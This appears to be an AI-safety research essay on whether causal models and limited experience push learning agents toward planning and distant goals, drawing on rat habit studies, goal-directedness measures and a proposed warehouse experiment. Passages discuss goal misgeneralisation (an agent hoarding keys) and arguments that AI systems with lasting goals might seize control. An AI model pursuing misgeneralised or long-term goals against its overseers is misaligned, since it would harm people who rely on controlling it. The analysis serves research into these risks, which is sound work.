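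Shimi noticed that habits don't perfectly match Shah's idea of agents without goals. Shah's other examples of such agents include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter A. These aren't habits in the psychologist's sense, because a habit was useful in the setting where the animal learned it.

In his reply to the post, Shah agreed that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, but pointed out that strong model-free agents usually look goal-directed too. His examples were OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games, and the version of AlphaZero that plays board games without searching ahead. He also sees a smooth range between habit and goal-directed thinking.

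One of his examples shows that an agent can look goal-directed without planning by consequences. An agent can solve any maze whose walls are all connected by following the wall on its right. It has no map and predicts nothing, yet it finds its way out of mazes it has never seen. But if we put something harmful at the exit, the agent will still go there. Its choices don't depend on the value of the outcome, so it isn't planning by consequences. Atari and Sokoban researchers often measure success in new situations, but that measure can't distinguish this agent from a planner.

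### How practice produces habits

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts on knowledge of what its actions lead to. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two changes that should affect the behavior of an animal that does. One reduces the value of the outcome, for instance by letting a rat eat until it is full. The other breaks the connection between action and outcome, so that pressing a lever no longer brings food.

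In outcome devaluation studies, researchers then test the animal without delivering food, so it can't learn during the test that the lever now leads to something unpleasant. In Adams's lever experiment, described earlier, devaluation had little effect on rats after long training.

Long training doesn't always make behavior insensitive to devaluation. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, review two exceptions. Rats that can choose between two actions with different rewards remain sensitive even after extensive training. The last action before the reward, such as going to the food tray after pressing the lever, also remains sensitive, though the evidence for this is thinner. Brain damage matters too. Heavily trained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still respond to devaluation,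 while damage to the prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

Daw and colleagues explain this pattern with two systems that each estimate the value of an action. One searches through a tree of likely consequences, and the other, which they call the cache, stores a single value for each action in each situation. Whichever system has the less uncertain estimate takes control. Tree search learns faster because one new observation immediately affects the values of all the actions that lead up to it. But every step of the search adds some error, whereas reading a stored value adds almost none.

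We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that, after n trials of an action, the cache has an uncertainty of 1/n. Tree search has an uncertainty of 0.2/n, plus 0.005 for each step it looks ahead. Because the world may change, both systems use only the last 100 trials.

| Case | Relevant trials | Steps of search | Uncertainty of cache | Uncertainty of tree search | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
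| Lever press, early in training | 20 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.020 | Tree search |
| Lever press, after long training | 100 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 | Cache |
| Food tray, after long training | 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.007 | Tree search |
| One of two levers, after long training | 50 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.014 | Tree search |

Pressing the lever becomes a habit after 80 trials, but going to the food tray never does, because planning it takes one less step of search. With two levers, each gets only half of the recent trials, so the cached values don't become reliable enough to replace planning. Daw and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulations.

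This account supports part of the four-step argument, since it implies that planning has the advantage when experience is scarce. It also implies that the advantage can disappear with practice, so an agent might learn a task quickly because it plans, then stop planning once it knows the task well.

The account is limited evidence about artificial agents. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce a qualitative pattern rather than exact data, and their model assumes that each step of search adds error. They also start with an animal that already has both systems and ask which should be in control. A neural network has to acquire a planning system first, and it may have no mechanism for comparing the two kinds of uncertainty.

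### What rewarded behaviour can select

Another approach is to ask which internal processes training will strengthen. In the behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, training selects whatever cognition produces rewarded behaviour. On this view, training strengthens planning, like any other cognition, when planning leads to behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives the network could have learned.

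Suppose a network can handle a task by habit or by planning. Habit earns a reward of 1 in familiar situations and 0 in unfamiliar ones. Planning works in every situation but takes an extra time step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it earns 0.99. If a share q of situations is unfamiliar, habit earns 1 − q on average, and planning earns more only if q is above 1%.

Early in training, or in an environment with endless new situations, q is large and planning has the advantage. If the agent keeps meeting the same situations, q falls below 1% and the advantage shifts to habit. This is similar to the pattern in Daw and colleagues' account, although the drawback of planning here is delay rather than error. If thinking caused no delay, as in many simulators that wait for the agent to act, reward alone would never favour habit in this example.

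This calculation assumes that both ways of acting are available. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it can strengthen planning only if partial planning already increases reward. The agent may learn a habit first because it is easier, leaving little reward for planning to add. Pre-training can change this, as in Hanna and Corrado's account of thinking.

Selection by reward also does not fully determine what a planner aims for. Ngo and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. They describe an experiment by Langosco and others in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, which each required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the agent skilfully collected far more than it could use. During training, an agent whose goal was to collect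 keys would have earned much the same reward as one whose goal was to open boxes.

A better causal model wouldn't correct such a mistake. Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with an accurate world model but a wrong estimate of what is rewarded, improving the world model can make it pursue the wrong outcome more competently.

### Measuring goal-directedness

To test whether causal learning makes agents more goal-directed, we would need to measure goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. For a given goal and level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves that level, so that they assume nothing about the agent except how well it pursues the goal. They choose the level that best predicts the agent's actions, then compare the prediction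 with a random guess:

score = average log probability under the goal-based prediction − average log probability under a random guess

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, so with natural logarithms

score = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

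A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for reaching the goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

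This measure can't answer the question about planning because it depends only on the agent's actions in the situations it meets. It therefore gives the two tic-tac-toe players the same score under the original rules. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to different situations. They suggest that changing the environment or examining the network's internals might distinguish an agent's true goals from ones that happen to fit its behavior.

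*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how fully an agent uses its abilities. It compares the agent's performance on block-stacking tasks with what those abilities should allow. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of them, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore score 1 without building the best tower. This measure comes closer to the last step of the four-step argument because it separates having an ability from using it. However, an agent could use all its abilities through well-trained habits.

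Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure is possible. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits an agent, not a property of the agent itself. They raise several problems:

- **What exactly is the goal?** A mouse heading for cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. These goals predict the same behaviour in the maze.
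- **What if actions make no difference?** If a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, random behaviour is as good as any other way of reaching it.
- **What if agents respond to each other?** Two mice competing for cheese each have to predict the other's choice, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows.
- **Where would the goal be inside the agent?** Different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal processes.

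The black hole is not a serious problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. All policies lead to the same result there, so the goal-based prediction is the same as a random guess and every policy scores 0. Uncertainty about the goal is a more serious problem, because more observations of the same behaviour won't resolve it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights can be hard to read, but it doesn't rule out readable plans, which the Sokoban researchers found in a network's activity.

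A test for planning can avoid part of this dispute because it doesn't need to identify the agent's final goal. If we make cheddar taste bad and the mouse immediately stops taking the route to cheddar, its choice depended on the value of cheddar. We still don't know whether it wanted cheddar or food in general, but we can compare two agents by making the same change for both.

### From planning to distant goals

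An agent can have a causal model without planning. One example is a policy that is trained with a model but then acts without it, if we count the unused model as part of the agent. An agent can also plan without pursuing distant goals. A minimax player, for example, works out the consequences of every move but has no preference about anything that happens after the game.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay on arguments that AI systems might seize control, distinguishes planning from having lasting preferences. These arguments require a system to value outcomes beyond the end of a training episode and to keep valuing the same outcomes from task to task. The essay accepts that planning uses limited data efficiently, but denies that a system that plans must therefore have such preferences.

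The essay gives the example of an assistant asked to make sure a user is on time for a meeting next Thursday. The assistant may plan several days ahead and deal with obstacles along the way. In its next task, it may investigate a scientific question and have no further interest in the meeting. Its goals come from the user's requests, so flexible planning doesn't require a permanent goal. The essay also argues that a permanent goal would compete with the task the agent is trained on, so training should tend to remove it.

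Ngo and colleagues give reasons to expect broader goals anyway. A language model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French, so it seems to have learned something more general than its training required. They suggest that a goal without a limit may be simpler for a network to represent than a limited one, such as "follow instructions up to a certain time". Developers may also train agents directly on long projects, such as scientific research.

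These are reasons to take distant goals seriously, but they don't come from sample efficiency. Causal learning saves as much experience on a task for an agent that plans only to the end of that task as for one that also cares about next year. In a related theorem, MacDermott and colleagues show that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. The reverse need not hold, so an agent can care about tomorrow and be indifferent to next week.

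### An experiment to test the link

Researchers could test whether having a causal model makes planning more likely by varying what a network learns about causes and then running a devaluation test. The environment could be a simulated warehouse in which levers move conveyor belts that carry boxes to coloured exits. A display shows the current reward for each exit.

1. **Vary causal knowledge.** Train two groups of identical networks for reward, each with an extra prediction task. One group predicts where boxes will go after each pull of a lever. The other predicts the pattern of some flashing lights that the levers don't affect, adjusted to be equally difficult.
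2. **Vary the amount of experience.** Give half of each group 1 million interactions and the other half 50 million.
3. **Teach values separately from routes.** In rooms with one lever, change the payments often, so that every network learns to read the display. In rooms where a box passes along several belts, keep the payments fixed, so that a network can succeed by habit.
4. **Check the causal model.** Freeze the weights and test whether researchers can read correct predictions from each network about combinations of levers it has never tried.
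5. **Change a value.** In a room with several belts, lower the payment at the usual exit and record the network's first choice, before any box arrives. In a control test, change the payment at an exit that no lever can reach.
6. **Change a connection.** Restore the payments, redirect one belt, and show the new direction on the belt. A planner should choose a different lever if its usual one now sends boxes to a worse exit.
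7. **Change the prediction inside the network.** Alter the internal activity that represents where a lever will send the box, and see whether the choice follows.

The researchers should compare networks that earn the same reward in the rooms with several belts. They should also compare networks that have had the same amount of training, because networks with causal knowledge may reach a given reward sooner, and longer training may produce habits. Two more agents would help check the tests. An agent that searches a correct model before every action should pass, while one that copies the first agent's choices at the usual payments into a table should fail.

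Researchers would need to train many networks, because results vary between training runs. If 60% of networks with causal knowledge planned, compared with 30% of those without it, they would need about 40 networks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If causal knowledge encourages planning, the group that learned about the belts should adapt more often on its first choice, even when both groups earn equal reward. If having little experience also matters, this difference should be largest after 1 million interactions. If both groups adapt equally often, even though only one can predict where the boxes will go, networks can acquire a causal model without becoming more likely to plan with it.
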